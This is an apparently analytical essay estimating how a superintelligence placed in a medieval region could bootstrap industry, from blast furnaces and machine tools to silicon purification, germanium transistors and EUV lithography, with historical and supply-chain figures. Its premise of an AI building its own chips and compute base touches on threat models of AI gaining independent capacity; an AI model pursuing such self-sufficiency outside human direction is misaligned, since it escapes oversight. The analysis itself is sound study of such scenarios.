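Larger furnaces get hotter. *The Rise of Steel Part I* explains that the heat a furnace produces grows with its volume, while the heat it loses grows with its surface area. Doubling every dimension produces eight times as much heat but loses only four times as much. In a tall enough furnace with a strong enough blast of air, the iron absorbs carbon from the charcoal, which lowers its melting point to about 1,150 °C, so the iron melts and runs out as a liquid.

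The blast furnace runs day and night for months. Munro estimates that the older forges made 20–30 tonnes of iron a year and that early English blast furnaces, around 1530, made about 200. The Belgian furnaces of 1750–1830 made 500–550 tonnes each. But if the waterwheel stops for long, the iron can solidify in the hearth, and the workers may have to break the furnace open to get it out.

The liquid iron contains 3–4% carbon, so it is good for pots and pipes but too brittle to forge. Workers have to melt it again in a second hearth, the finery, where a stream of air burns out the carbon. Munro estimates that this step loses about a quarter of the iron.

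A superintelligence in northern China could skip much of this stage, because ironmakers there already had blast furnaces. Devereaux mentions evidence that they used coke (coal baked to drive out impurities) as early as the eleventh century. Europeans first smelted iron successfully with coke in 1709.

### Ten tonnes of bar iron

Ten tonnes of bar iron would be enough for perhaps ten large machine tools. Suppose the superintelligence wants that much every year and relies on coppice like that in Belgium.

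At Crew's rates, making ten tonnes of iron takes 1,000 tonnes of charcoal and 250,000 worker-days, which is a year's work for a thousand people working 250 days a year.

With a larger bloomery, the charcoal needed is 146 tonnes by Devereaux's figures. That requires about 575 cords of wood, which take about 2,000 worker-days at three and a half per cord. Smelting and forging 105 blooms at six worker-days each adds 630. If a miner can dig and wash a quarter of a tonne of ore a day, the 123 tonnes of ore add about 490. The total is roughly 3,000 worker-days.

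Making ten tonnes of bar iron with a blast furnace takes 13.3 tonnes of raw iron, because some is lost in the finery. The Belgian study estimates that making and refining each tonne of raw iron takes three tonnes of charcoal, so the total is 40 tonnes of charcoal, which takes 550 worker-days to produce. With about ten people at the furnace and ten at the forge, smelting and refining take about 260 more worker-days, and supplying 40 tonnes of ore takes another 160.

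| Method | Charcoal | Coppice | Worker-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small bloomery, at Crew's rates | 1,000 t | 2,800 ha | 250,000 |
| Larger bloomery with water power | 146 t | 400 ha | about 3,000 |
| Blast furnace and finery | 40 t | 110 ha | about 1,000 |

The last two labour totals leave out hauling and repairs, so they are probably too low. Devereaux's estimate of 80,000 worker-days just for the charcoal behind a Roman legion's 44 tonnes of iron would imply higher totals, but he seems to have misplaced a decimal point. That charcoal comes to about 2,500 cords, which at his three or four days per cord would take nearer 9,000 worker-days.

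In the region with one million people, the superintelligence starts with about 12,500 workers. If a tenth of them made iron, they would produce about 12 tonnes a year at Crew's rates, or about 3,000 tonnes at the blast furnace's rates. Making 3,000 tonnes a year would require about 34,000 hectares of coppice, close to a tenth of the region's area sown with grain.

However, a blast furnace makes its share of the ten tonnes in nine or ten days, and nobody would build one for so little metal. The region has to build the entire furnace, along with its dam, waterwheel, bellows and roads, before it gets the first bar.

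### Steel

Steel has more carbon than bar iron and less than cast iron, and the steel smiths use for tools usually has under 1%. It can cut iron, so anyone machining iron parts needs some. The old European method was to pack thin iron rods in charcoal and heat them for several days while carbon soaked in unevenly. *The Rise of Steel Part I* estimates that this took another 20 kilograms of charcoal for each kilogram of steel.

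In the early 1740s the English clockmaker Benjamin Huntsman melted steel in clay pots, and the melting spread the carbon evenly. Steelmakers in India were already making a crucible steel called wootz, which Devereaux describes, by a different method. A superintelligence with good trade routes could buy some. The clay pots crack easily and hold only small amounts, but a cutting tool needs hard steel only at its edge. One tonne of steel would make 2,000 tool bits of half a kilogram each.

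Large beams, rails and boilers need a cheaper process. Bessemer's converter blows air through several tonnes of molten iron. The oxygen burns out the carbon and silicon, which releases enough heat to keep the metal liquid without other fuel. The blow takes about 20 minutes. Blowing for too long leaves oxygen in the steel, which makes it crumble when hot. Robert Mushet solved this by adding an alloy of iron, carbon and manganese at the end.

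The shell of the first converter can be iron plate with a heat-resistant lining, so building it doesn't require tonnes of steel. Supplying the air is harder. Burning 4% carbon and 1% silicon out of five tonnes of iron takes about 1,200 cubic metres of air, at enough pressure to keep the liquid metal from running down into the air holes. Compressing that much air in 20 minutes takes about 100 kilowatts, the power of more than 30 medieval waterwheels, so steam engines would probably have to come first.

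### Copper and electricity

Copper melts at 1,085 °C, and people had been smelting it for thousands of years by 1200. Craftsmen also knew how to make wire by pulling metal through smaller and smaller holes. But their copper would often have been poor for electrical work, because even small amounts of impurities reduce its conductivity. Around 1860 the chemist Augustus Matthiessen tested copper for telegraph cables and found that a Spanish sample conducted only 14% as well as pure copper.

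Impure copper is usually refined by dissolving it and depositing it again with an electric current, which leaves most of the impurities behind. That takes electricity, and generators need copper. The first current can come from a battery made of copper and zinc discs with salty cloth between them, which can refine enough copper for a small generator. A waterwheel then turns the generator, whose current refines enough copper for a bigger one.

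Knowledge would help more with building generators than with almost any other step in the chain. Michael Faraday showed in 1831 that moving a wire near a magnet produces a current, but practical generators appeared only around 1870. Much of the delay was spent discovering ideas that can now be explained in a page, such as using the generator's own current to strengthen its magnets. A modest generator needs soft iron, a straight shaft, good bearings and some tens of kilograms of copper wire wrapped in varnished silk. Badly wrapped wire short-circuits and burns out, so most of the labour is slow, careful winding.

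The superintelligence could also smelt iron with electricity. If it brings the 37,500 panels that a thousand chips need, but runs only one server and keeps the others in reserve, it has nearly three megawatts of average power to spare. In the 1910s, Swedish ironworks smelted ore in furnaces heated by electricity, which needed charcoal only to remove the oxygen. At about 2,300 kilowatt-hours per tonne, the spare power could in principle smelt more than 10,000 tonnes of iron a year, matching the output of 20 of the Belgian furnaces.

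In practice it would achieve much less, because the furnaces would cool every night and the workers would first have to make heavy copper cables and carbon electrodes. Still, a solar farm might help a medieval ironworks more than any single piece of advice, and bringing one would probably change the system's timetable by years.

### How a tool makes a more accurate tool

A worker who copies a ruler also copies its errors. Tools improve only if some step removes errors that the older tool had, and machinists found several ways to do this.

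The first problem is to make a flat surface without having one to compare it with. A worker coats a metal plate with a thin film of pigment and presses it against a second plate. The pigment marks the high spots, and the worker scrapes them down. After many rounds the two plates match, but one may bulge while the other is hollow. A third plate settles the matter. Let a, b and c be the heights of the bulges, with a hollow counting as negative. If every pair matches, then

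a + b = 0, b + c = 0 and a + c = 0

and the only solution is that all three are zero. Turning the plates between comparisons catches twisted surfaces too. Joseph Whitworth made the method widely known in 1840, and it needs only cast iron, a hard scraper, pigment and weeks of patience. A medieval workshop could plausibly do it in the first year if it can get good castings.

A straight, flat guide then makes other tools more accurate. James Watt thought of a much more efficient steam engine in 1765, but it needed a piston that fitted closely in its cylinder. Boring machines of the time carried the cutter on the end of a long bar held only at the other end, so the bar sagged and the cutter followed the faults in the casting. In 1775 John Wilkinson ran the bar through the cylinder and supported it at both ends. Watt's business partner, Matthew Boulton, reported that one of Wilkinson's cylinders,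 1.27 metres wide, was nowhere off by more than the thickness of an old shilling, about a millimetre. Watt's engines burnt roughly a third as much coal as Newcomen's for the same work.

Henry Maudslay's lathe, from around 1800, did something similar for screws. A long master screw moves the cutting tool along a flat guide while gears turn the workpiece, so the new screw copies the master's spacing. The nut on the master screw grips many threads at once, which partly averages out their errors. If the errors are random, gripping n threads reduces them by a factor of √n, so with 25 threads an error of 0.1 millimetres falls to 0.02. The worker can then use the new screw as the next master and repeat the process.

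Averaging can't correct an error that all the threads share, so machinists also have to measure. A good screw helps here too. If it advances one millimetre per turn and carries a dial with 100 marks, each mark represents a hundredth of a millimetre. Maudslay's measuring instrument could reportedly detect differences of a few thousandths of a millimetre. Worn bearings or a rise in temperature can still spoil the work, and each improved tool has to be useful enough to justify the skilled labour that went into it.

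### Was precision what stopped Babbage?

People who doubt that a superintelligence could industrialise quickly sometimes cite Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century but never finished building one. They usually say that the workshops of his time could not make the parts accurately enough.

Babbage began with a difference engine, a machine that calculates mathematical tables by repeated addition. His engineer, Joseph Clement, had worked for Maudslay. In 1832 Clement assembled about a seventh of the calculating mechanism, with nearly 2,000 parts, according to INCOIS's *Babbage's difference engine*. That section works, but Babbage and Clement then quarrelled over money, and the government abandoned the project after spending about £17,500, the price of some 20 steam locomotives.

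In 1985 the Science Museum in London set out to build Babbage's later design, Difference Engine No. 2, to find out whether he could have built it and whether it would have worked. The museum finished the main part in June 1991 and the printer in 2002 (Science Museum Group, *Difference Engine No.2*). Swade (2023), who led the project, writes in *Babbage Engine* that the finished machine has 8,000 parts and works as Babbage intended.

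The museum concluded that politics, society and money had stopped Babbage, but building the machine in a modern workshop doesn't by itself prove that a Victorian workshop could have built it. Tech Monitor reported at the time that the builders used modern machining, with materials available in the nineteenth century, and spent five years and £750,000. The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* points out that Babbage's drawings left out the methods of manufacture and the permitted errors, so the engineers had to supply them.

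Two other facts make the museum's conclusion convincing. Its engineers found that Clement's surviving parts matched one another to within about 0.05 millimetres, and they made the new parts no more accurate than that. The Swedish printer Georg Scheutz and his son Edvard used much more ordinary tools to build a simpler difference engine, which was working by 1843.

Precision was therefore good enough in 1830s London, but thousands of accurate parts were still very expensive. At two days per part, 8,000 parts would take one skilled worker 64 years. A superintelligence could organise the work better than Babbage did, and a king could pay for it, but in 1200 it would also lack Clement's lathes.

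### Which delays knowledge removes

A superintelligence could avoid most of the dead ends in early ironmaking because it would already know what works. Abraham Darby smelted iron with coke in 1709, but according to *The Rise of Steel Part I*, coke furnaces made only a tenth of Britain's raw iron in 1750 and almost 80% in 1788. Early coke iron had too much sulphur to be made into bars, until larger, hotter furnaces removed it. Williams argues in *The performance of Abraham Darby I's coke furnace revisited, part 2* that Darby's own furnace made half as much iron as it could have, partly because its workers spent so long filling moulds for pots. In 1784 Henry Cort found a way to refine iron with coal, but his furnaces had sand floors that could turn half of the iron into slag. Joseph Hall later replaced the sand with iron oxide. A superintelligence would start with large furnaces for smelting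 and iron oxide floors for refining, and would heat the air before blowing it in, a method first patented in 1828.

A superintelligence would also save fuel at once by improving charcoal kilns. Modern kilns can turn up to 40% of the wood's weight into charcoal, compared with 14% for medieval kilns, so better kilns could more than halve the woodland each furnace needs. Persuading workers to change their methods may take longer. Kiel University's *Smelting Science* describes smelting masters who found the right mix of charcoals only after many runs and then preferred never to change it.

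Hauling gets hardly faster. A furnace of the Belgian size takes in about 3,200 tonnes of ore and charcoal a year, or roughly 7,000 ox-cart loads, which is about 20 a day. Woodcutting stays slow too. At Hopewell Furnace in Pennsylvania, 116 of the 225 people on the payroll in 1851–53 cut wood, according to Iron Allentown PA's *Harvesting Wood*. Good steel axes and saws would help, but a newly planted coppice still takes 8 to 20 years before its first harvest.

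Larger furnaces take longer to dry because drying time rises with the square of the wall's thickness. A solid clay wall half a metre thick would need about 300 days, compared with 12 for the ten-centimetre wall. Masons can avoid this by building with bricks that have already dried, but they still have to warm a new furnace slowly for weeks. Large iron castings also change shape for months after they cool, so machinists traditionally left them outdoors before cutting them to their final size.

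Britain took 147 years to get from Darby's coke smelting to Bessemer's converter. Japanese craftsmen in the 1850s, working from a book, took seven years to get a blast furnace running. Once it had a working blast furnace, a superintelligence would still need a coal mine with steam pumps, several generations of machine tools, and enough machinists to use them. An apprentice traditionally trained for about seven years. Much of this can happen at the same time, so a reasonable guess is 15 to 25 years from the first trial furnace to a workshop as good as Clement's. This assumes that coal and ore are close together and that a king keeps funding the work for two decades.

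## Purifying silicon and the other materials of a chip

A workshop as good as Clement's can cut metal to within a twentieth of a millimetre, but a chip also needs silicon far purer than any metal the region has made. Bessemer's steel turned brittle when it contained roughly one part phosphorus in a thousand. The best grade of silicon may contain about three atoms of phosphorus and similar elements per hundred billion.

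### Why a few atoms matter

Each atom in a silicon crystal uses four electrons to bond with its neighbours, which leaves almost none free to carry a current. A phosphorus atom has a fifth electron that comes loose easily. The crystal's conductivity depends on how many loose electrons it has:

σ = q × n × μ

Here σ is the conductivity, q is the charge of an electron, n is the number of free electrons per cubic centimetre and μ measures how easily those electrons move. Pure silicon at room temperature has about 10 billion free electrons per cubic centimetre, among 5 × 10²² atoms. If one atom in a billion is phosphorus, n rises to about 50 trillion and the silicon conducts several thousand times better.

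Chipmakers form transistors by adding phosphorus or boron to chosen parts of the silicon, and they can control the result only if the silicon contained almost none of either beforehand. Iron and copper atoms also do damage, by trapping electrons and letting current leak.

*Analysis of the Electricity Consumption for the Production of Electronic-Grade Polysilicon* (Brailovsky, Gervais and Nold, 2025) lists the impurity limits in China's national standard. For the top grade, metals such as iron, copper and sodium may make up at most 0.1 parts per billion by weight. In a ten-kilogram batch, that is one microgram, about the weight of a speck of iron as wide as a hair. The air in a medieval workshop contains many such specks, especially if smiths work nearby.

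### From quartz to wafer

Silicon starts as quartz, which is silicon dioxide. As in a blast furnace, carbon takes the oxygen away:

SiO₂ + 2C → Si + 2CO

Silicon binds oxygen more tightly than iron does, so the reaction needs about 2,000 °C. Industrial furnaces reach this temperature with an electric arc between carbon electrodes, and use 10–11 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of silicon. The product, metallurgical silicon, is 98.5–99.5% pure. Most of it goes into aluminium alloys and silicones. Only small quantities become semiconductors, according to the US Geological Survey's page *Silicon Statistics and Information*.

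The next step turns the silicon into a liquid, because distilling a liquid is much easier than picking stray atoms out of a solid. Powdered silicon reacts with hydrogen chloride gas at about 300 °C:

Si + 3HCl → SiHCl₃ + H₂

Trichlorosilane (SiHCl₃) boils at 32 °C, and most impurities form compounds that boil at other temperatures, so distillation can separate them. If each evaporation produced vapour with a fifth as much phosphorus as the liquid below it, nine in a row would reduce the phosphorus by a factor of 5⁹, or nearly two million. A tall distillation column does many evaporations in one pass. Brailovsky and colleagues count five rounds of distillation for chips, compared with three for solar panels. The German silicon producer Wacker states in its *Annual Report 2022* that the critical impurities in its product are at the level of parts per trillion.

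A pre-industrial region could make hydrogen chloride from salt and sulphuric acid, but the pipes would be harder to make. Trichlorosilane catches fire easily and forms hydrochloric acid in damp air, so one leaking joint could injure workers and corrode the equipment, and the corrosion would put iron back into the product.

In the Siemens process, the purified vapour flows with hydrogen over thin silicon rods that an electric current keeps at about 1,100 °C. The hydrogen removes the chlorine, and the silicon settles on the rods. Rods for solar panels thicken by up to 1.9 millimetres an hour, and slides from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers put a run at three to five days. Manufacturers grow rods for chips at about half that speed to keep them even, so a run probably takes about a week. The result is polysilicon, a solid made of many small crystals. Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon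 Production Processes* puts the purity of the electronic grade at ten or eleven nines, meaning at least 99.99999999%.

Brailovsky and colleagues estimate that a whole plant uses 92–124 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of this grade. Wacker paid for their study, and producers publish little data, but PV Tech's *Reducing polysilicon materials costs* gives a similar range of 90 to more than 140. It also explains that plants use two separate power lines because a power failure would be dangerous. The superintelligence's solar panels would stop producing power every evening, so its plant would need large batteries or generators driven by steam or water.

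Boundaries between the small crystals in polysilicon disturb the current, so chipmakers melt it at 1,414 °C and grow one large crystal from it. In the Czochralski method, a machine dips a small seed crystal into the melt and slowly pulls it up while turning it. Silicon freezes onto the seed and extends its crystal pattern. Melting a kilogram takes less than one kilowatt-hour, but the furnace has to stay hot for days, which raises the total to tens of kilowatt-hours.

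Freezing molten silicon also removes some impurities, because many impurity atoms fit better in the liquid than in the crystal. The concentration of iron in the growing crystal is only about a hundred-thousandth of that in the melt. For boron, it is about 80% of that in the melt, so distillation has to remove the boron beforehand.

Molten silicon attacks almost any container. Crystal growers use crucibles of fused quartz, which must also be very pure because they slowly dissolve, releasing oxygen and any impurities into the silicon. A graphite holder supports the crucible as it softens in the heat, and argon keeps out the air. Once the crystal has grown, machines saw it into wafers with diamond-coated wire, etch away the saw damage with acid and polish the surface.

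| Stage | Temperature | Purity | Electricity per kg | Main needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metallurgical silicon | about 2,000 °C | 98.5–99.5% | 10–11 kWh | quartz, charcoal or coke, carbon electrodes |
| Trichlorosilane | 300 °C, then 30–60 °C to distil | critical impurities at parts per trillion | about 9 kWh | hydrogen chloride, leak-tight columns |
| Polysilicon | about 1,100 °C | 10–11 nines | about 66 kWh | hydrogen, steady power |
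| Single crystal | 1,414 °C | similar, plus some oxygen | tens of kWh | quartz crucible, graphite, argon |
| Polished wafer | near room temperature | similar, with a clean surface | varies | diamond, acids, very pure water |

The plant total of 92–124 kilowatt-hours covers the trichlorosilane and polysilicon stages together, including supporting equipment.

A superintelligence would need little silicon. An H100 processor covers about eight square centimetres, so a modern wafer 300 millimetres across fits about 60. If half of them work, 1,000 processors take 33 wafers, weighing 4.3 kilograms in total. Sawing and trimming waste a lot, so suppose the workers start with ten kilograms of polysilicon. Even at 250 kilowatt-hours per kilogram for all the stages, that takes 2,500 kilowatt-hours, which one of the superintelligence's 24-kilowatt servers uses in a little over four days. Memory chips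 would add several times as much, but the total would still be small. The difficulty is building equipment clean enough to make the first kilogram that is pure enough to use.

### Water, acid and light-sensitive coatings

Fabs wash wafers repeatedly with ultrapure water, because ordinary distilled water would leave traces of metal. *The Silicon Leash*, a blog post by dnhkng about AI's dependence on the chip industry, puts a fab's use at 2 to 10 million gallons (roughly 8 to 38 million litres) a day. A workshop making a few wafers a week could manage with a tiny fraction of that. It would still need fine filters and ion-exchange resins, which are plastic beads that swap dissolved metals for hydrogen, and it would need some organic chemistry first to make the resins.

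Hydrofluoric acid strips silicon dioxide from a wafer. Chemists make it by heating the mineral fluorspar with sulphuric acid. The reaction is simple, but the product eats glass and causes deep burns, and chipmakers need it almost free of metals. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits, is a precise mixture of organic compounds, and a few Japanese companies make most of the advanced kinds. In 2019 Japan tightened its controls on exports of photoresist and hydrofluoric acid to South Korea, and the world's largest memory chipmakers had to look for other sources. South Korea had plenty of chemists, but chipmakers need months or years to test a new supplier's product.

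### Plenty of ore, few refineries

Silicon is the second most common element in the Earth's crust, after oxygen. USGS's *Silicon* (2026) estimates that China made almost 80% of the world's silicon materials in 2025, when oversupply pushed prices down. Far fewer companies can make silicon pure enough for electronics.

Gallium shows most clearly the difference between having ore and being able to refine it. Makers of radio chips, lasers and LEDs use it in place of silicon. Schnebele (2026) estimates in *Gallium*, a USGS summary, that the world's bauxite (aluminium ore) contains more than a million tonnes of gallium. Refineries produced about 900 tonnes in 2025, so the bauxite holds more than a thousand years' output at that rate, though nobody could recover all of it. China produced 99% of that year's gallium. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped producing it between 2013 and 2016, and the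 United States has recovered none from ore since 1987.

China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024. The average price of American gallium imports rose by about a third in 2025, but the quantity more than doubled, so buyers evidently found other routes. In November 2025 China suspended the ban for a year. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that China has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the ban on sales to American military users remains in force.

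The same ban hit germanium harder. Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*, estimates that American imports of the metal fell by 67% in 2025. Its price in Europe rose from $3,150 to $5,380 per kilogram between January and October. Refiners recover germanium from zinc ores and some coals, so its supply depends on how much zinc and coal people mine and on whether refiners install the extra equipment needed to recover it.

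Chipmakers use neon in some of the lasers that print circuits. Neon makes up about 18 millionths of the air, so the raw supply can't run out. dnhkng estimates that Ukraine supplied roughly half of all chip-grade neon before 2022. The neon came from plants that separated air to supply oxygen to steelworks, and the war stopped production. Any country could have made it, but only after building and testing the right equipment.

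Helium is closer to being scarce underground, because only some natural gas fields contain useful amounts. Even so, *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026) lists identified resources of about 40 billion cubic metres, or about 200 years of production at the 2025 rate. Qatar produced a third of the 2025 total. In 2026 the Iran war closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) reports that strikes damaged Qatari infrastructure and that Russia restricted its exports.

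Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, was especially exposed. It bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). China then temporarily stopped its own helium exports on 10 July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*). The Japanese supplier Nippon Sanso raised its helium prices by more than 30% (Chiang, 2026, *Nippon Sanso raises helium prices over 30%*). By mid-July the United States had become the leading helium supplier to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

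Chipmaking continued anyway. In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), the chemist Sophia Hayes said she had not heard of any plant closing, even though about 30% of the world's helium supply was cut off and nothing affordable could replace it. The South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix said it had enough stock and several suppliers. These shocks are good evidence that supply is concentrated, but they don't show that losing one large supplier stops the industry. A superintelligence in 1200 would have no stockpile and no second supplier if one of its workshops failed.

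The supply of high-purity quartz for crucibles is also concentrated. USGS's *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (2026) defines it as natural quartz with less than 100 parts per million of impurities and counts two American producers, both near Spruce Pine, North Carolina. *Semiconductor's Reliance on North Carolina* (2026), from the investment firm Konvoy, puts Spruce Pine's share of the world's supply at 70–90%. Hurricane Helene closed the mines in September 2024 and destroyed much of the local railway, but the mines reopened within weeks.

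North Carolina would be practically out of reach from medieval Eurasia, but a region that has learned to purify silicon could make its own silica for crucibles. Making trichlorosilane also produces silicon tetrachloride, and burning that in a flame of hydrogen and oxygen gives silica purer than most natural quartz, though it costs more. The first crucibles would have to be made from the best local quartz, washed in acid.

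### Starting with germanium

The first transistor, which Bell Labs built in 1947, used germanium. Germanium melts at 938 °C and hardly reacts with graphite, so workers can melt it in a graphite tray. It also tolerates more impurity than silicon, because pure germanium at room temperature already has more than 2,000 times as many free electrons as pure silicon. But germanium transistors leak current as they warm up, and most stop working properly at around 80 °C.

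In the early 1950s William Pfann of Bell Labs found a simple way to purify it. In his method, zone refining, a heater moves slowly along a germanium bar and melts a narrow zone. Impurities that prefer the liquid travel with the zone to the far end, which workers then cut off. After one pass, the concentration at distance x from the start is

C(x) = C₀ × [1 − (1 − k) × exp(−kx/L)]

where C₀ is the original concentration, L is the length of the molten zone and k is the impurity's concentration in the new solid divided by that in the liquid. Phosphorus in germanium has a k of about 0.1, so one pass leaves a tenth of it at the front of the bar. Six passes can bring that down to nearly a millionth. At ten centimetres an hour, six passes along a 30-centimetre bar take 18 hours. Boron in silicon has a k of about 0.8, so the same six passes would leave a quarter of it, which is one reason silicon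 needs distillation.

Bell Labs purified germanium to about one harmful atom in ten billion using graphite, quartz tubes, hydrogen and well-controlled electric heaters. The germanium came from zinc smelters and, in Britain, from the dust in coal flues. Refiners treated this material with hydrochloric acid, distilled off germanium tetrachloride at 83 °C, reacted this with water to form an oxide, and heated the oxide in hydrogen to get the metal. Smelters at Zawar in India were probably distilling zinc by 1200, so a well-connected ruler could obtain the right kind of ore.

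The amount of germanium needed is also modest. IBM's 7090 computer of 1959 had about 50,000 germanium transistors. At 50 milligrams of germanium each, including waste, they would need 2.5 kilograms. If zinc concentrate contains 100 grams of germanium per tonne and refiners recover half, 50 tonnes of concentrate would supply that amount.

Bell Labs and its successors took about a decade to get from the first transistor to pure silicon, but they could buy acids, gases, quartz and meters from existing industries. A superintelligence would have to build those industries, though it could start on them while machinists were still improving their lathes. A reasonable guess is five to ten years from a workshop as good as Clement's to germanium transistors, and another ten to electronic-grade silicon. On that estimate, it would have pure silicon 30 to 45 years after the first trial furnace.

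Germanium transistors could control the silicon furnaces and carry telephone calls between towns, but they couldn't replace the superintelligence's own chips. One H100 has 80 billion transistors, and making that many separate germanium transistors would take 4,000 tonnes of germanium. At ten seconds per transistor, it would also take more than 100,000 worker-years. Replacing even one of the original chips therefore requires a way to make billions of transistors at once.

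## Making chips: lithography, equipment and suppliers

Chipmakers print billions of transistors at once using photolithography, a process similar to making prints from a photographic negative. Light carries the pattern from a plate, called a mask, onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. A pattern with a billion transistors takes about as long to print as one with ten.

### Building a circuit in layers

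A chip is a stack of patterned layers, with the transistors at the bottom and the wires that connect them above. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced printing machines, divides the work on each layer into seven steps. One machine deposits a thin film of metal, insulator or semiconductor on the wafer, and another coats the film with photoresist. The printing machine projects the pattern onto the photoresist. Baking and a liquid developer fix the pattern and open gaps in the photoresist. Reactive gases etch away the film exposed by the gaps. For some layers, a beam of ions then dopes the silicon by driving in atoms such as phosphorus or boron. Workers or machines strip off the remaining photoresist and start on the next layer.

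A simple chip of the early 1970s needed about half a dozen masks, while a leading processor today needs around 80. ASML says the whole process takes hundreds of steps and up to six months. With so many steps, each one has to work almost every time. If a chip has a 99.9% chance of surviving each of 500 steps, 61% of chips survive them all, but if the chance is 99%, fewer than 1% do.

### Yield

Yield is the share of finished chips that work. The simplest formula for it is

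Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. An H100 covers about 8.1 square centimetres. In a very good fab, with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the formula gives a yield of 44%, so a wafer with room for 60 of them produces about 27 good ones.

Intel's first processor, the 4004 of 1971, covers about 0.12 square centimetres. In a much dirtier workshop, with five defects per square centimetre, 55% of chips that size would work. For the H100, the formula gives about one working chip in 500 quadrillion. A superintelligence with a poor workshop could therefore make small chips and throw away the bad ones, but it couldn't get a working large chip just by making more of them.

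The formula somewhat underestimates how many large chips will work, because real defects tend to cluster and leave other parts of the wafer clean. Nvidia also designs its chips with spare sections. The full H100 design has 144 processing blocks, and the version for AI servers uses at most 132 of them, so a defect in one block doesn't necessarily ruin the chip.

Most of the effort in a fab goes into keeping D low. dnhkng describes clean rooms with fewer than one particle per cubic foot of air. Nobody in 1200 could keep a whole building that clean, but a small sealed cabinet with filtered air is much easier to keep clean than a room full of people, and modern fabs also carry wafers in sealed boxes.

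### Printing with extreme ultraviolet light

The smallest feature that a printing machine can make is

CD = k₁ × λ/NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k₁ depends on the rest of the process. The best machines using 193-nanometre deep ultraviolet light can print features a little under 40 nanometres wide in one exposure. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With k₁ at 0.32 and NA at 0.33, the formula gives 13 nanometres. *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography* (Middleton, 2024) gives the same figure.

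Making this light is difficult. A generator inside the machine fires 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum, and a carbon dioxide laser hits each droplet twice. The first pulse flattens it and the second turns it into a plasma hot enough to give off EUV light. A curved mirror collects the light and sends it towards the mask.

The machine needs a vacuum because air absorbs EUV light. Glass absorbs it too, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss makes these mirrors with up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. A single layer would reflect about 1% of the light, according to Winston. The reflections from all the layers add up, but each mirror still reflects only about 70%. The machine has eleven mirrors, according to *Inside ASML*. At 70% each, less than 2% of the light (0.7¹¹) reaches the wafer.

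Each layer also has to line up with those beneath it, to within 1.1 nanometres according to *Inside ASML*. A silicon wafer 300 millimetres across expands by about 0.8 nanometres when it warms by a thousandth of a degree, which uses up most of that tolerance. This is why ASML's *Financial performance* treats such a small temperature change as potentially serious.

*How ASML took over the chipmaking chessboard* (MIT Technology Review, 2024) reports that ASML took 17 years to develop EUV, and dates the company's dominance to 2017. Middleton writes that ASML shipped the first pre-production machine on its current platform in 2010. ASML therefore needed about seven more years after it had a machine that could print, and a better initial design would not have eliminated all of them.

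A chipmaker can also do without EUV by splitting a dense pattern into two or four sparser ones and printing them one after another. The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips* describes Chinese firms using this method, called multi-patterning, to get finer detail from older ASML machines, though it makes production slower and more complex. TSMC of Taiwan used only deep ultraviolet light to print Nvidia's A100 of 2020, which has 54 billion transistors and on which many companies trained large AI models. EUV is therefore a poor candidate for the one obstacle that a superintelligence could never get around, although even the older machines are far beyond what Clement's workshop could build.

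### One company and its suppliers

ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. It currently makes two kinds:

| | Standard EUV (NXE:3800E) | High-NA EUV (EXE:5200B) |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical aperture | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Smallest feature | 13 nm | 8 nm |
| Wafers per hour | 220 | 175 |
| Approximate price | $180–200 million | $380 million |

In early 2024, Tom's Hardware reported a price of $380 million for each machine in ASML's high-NA series (*ASML's High-NA chipmaking tool will cost $380 million*). Each machine weighs 150 tonnes and travels in 250 crates. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, according to *The world’s most complex machine* (2026).

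ASML estimates that about 80% of its materials and parts come from outside suppliers. Its *2025 Annual Report* lists 5,100 suppliers and more than 44,000 employees. These employees mostly assemble parts made by others, but they still outnumber the 12,500 workers the superintelligence could gather at the start by more than three to one.

ASML recorded sales of only 48 EUV machines in 2025. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the standard type at around 65 machines in 2026. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was studying another 30% for 2028, which would bring capacity to more than 100 a year. As of October, Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) reports that the planned supply will not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, adds that some customers have already shown interest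 in machines for 2029 and 2030.

Low sales partly explain why only ASML sells EUV machines. Its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, also worked on EUV but dropped it, and a market for a few dozen machines a year could hardly have repaid all three companies' investments. The lack of other sellers is therefore partly a result of cost, as with neon and gallium, and doesn't prove that nobody else could learn to make the machines. The number of suppliers ASML relies on matters more to a superintelligence starting in 1200, because it gives a rough idea of how many different things the superintelligence would have to learn to make.

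### What a fab costs, and how little of one is needed

dnhkng puts a leading fab at $20–40 billion and three to five years of construction. *Slowing Moore’s Law* traces the rise from $1.5 billion in 1998 to $5 billion in 2010. The pattern has a name, Rock's law, after an early investor in Intel who noted that the cost of chipmaking tools doubled about every four years.

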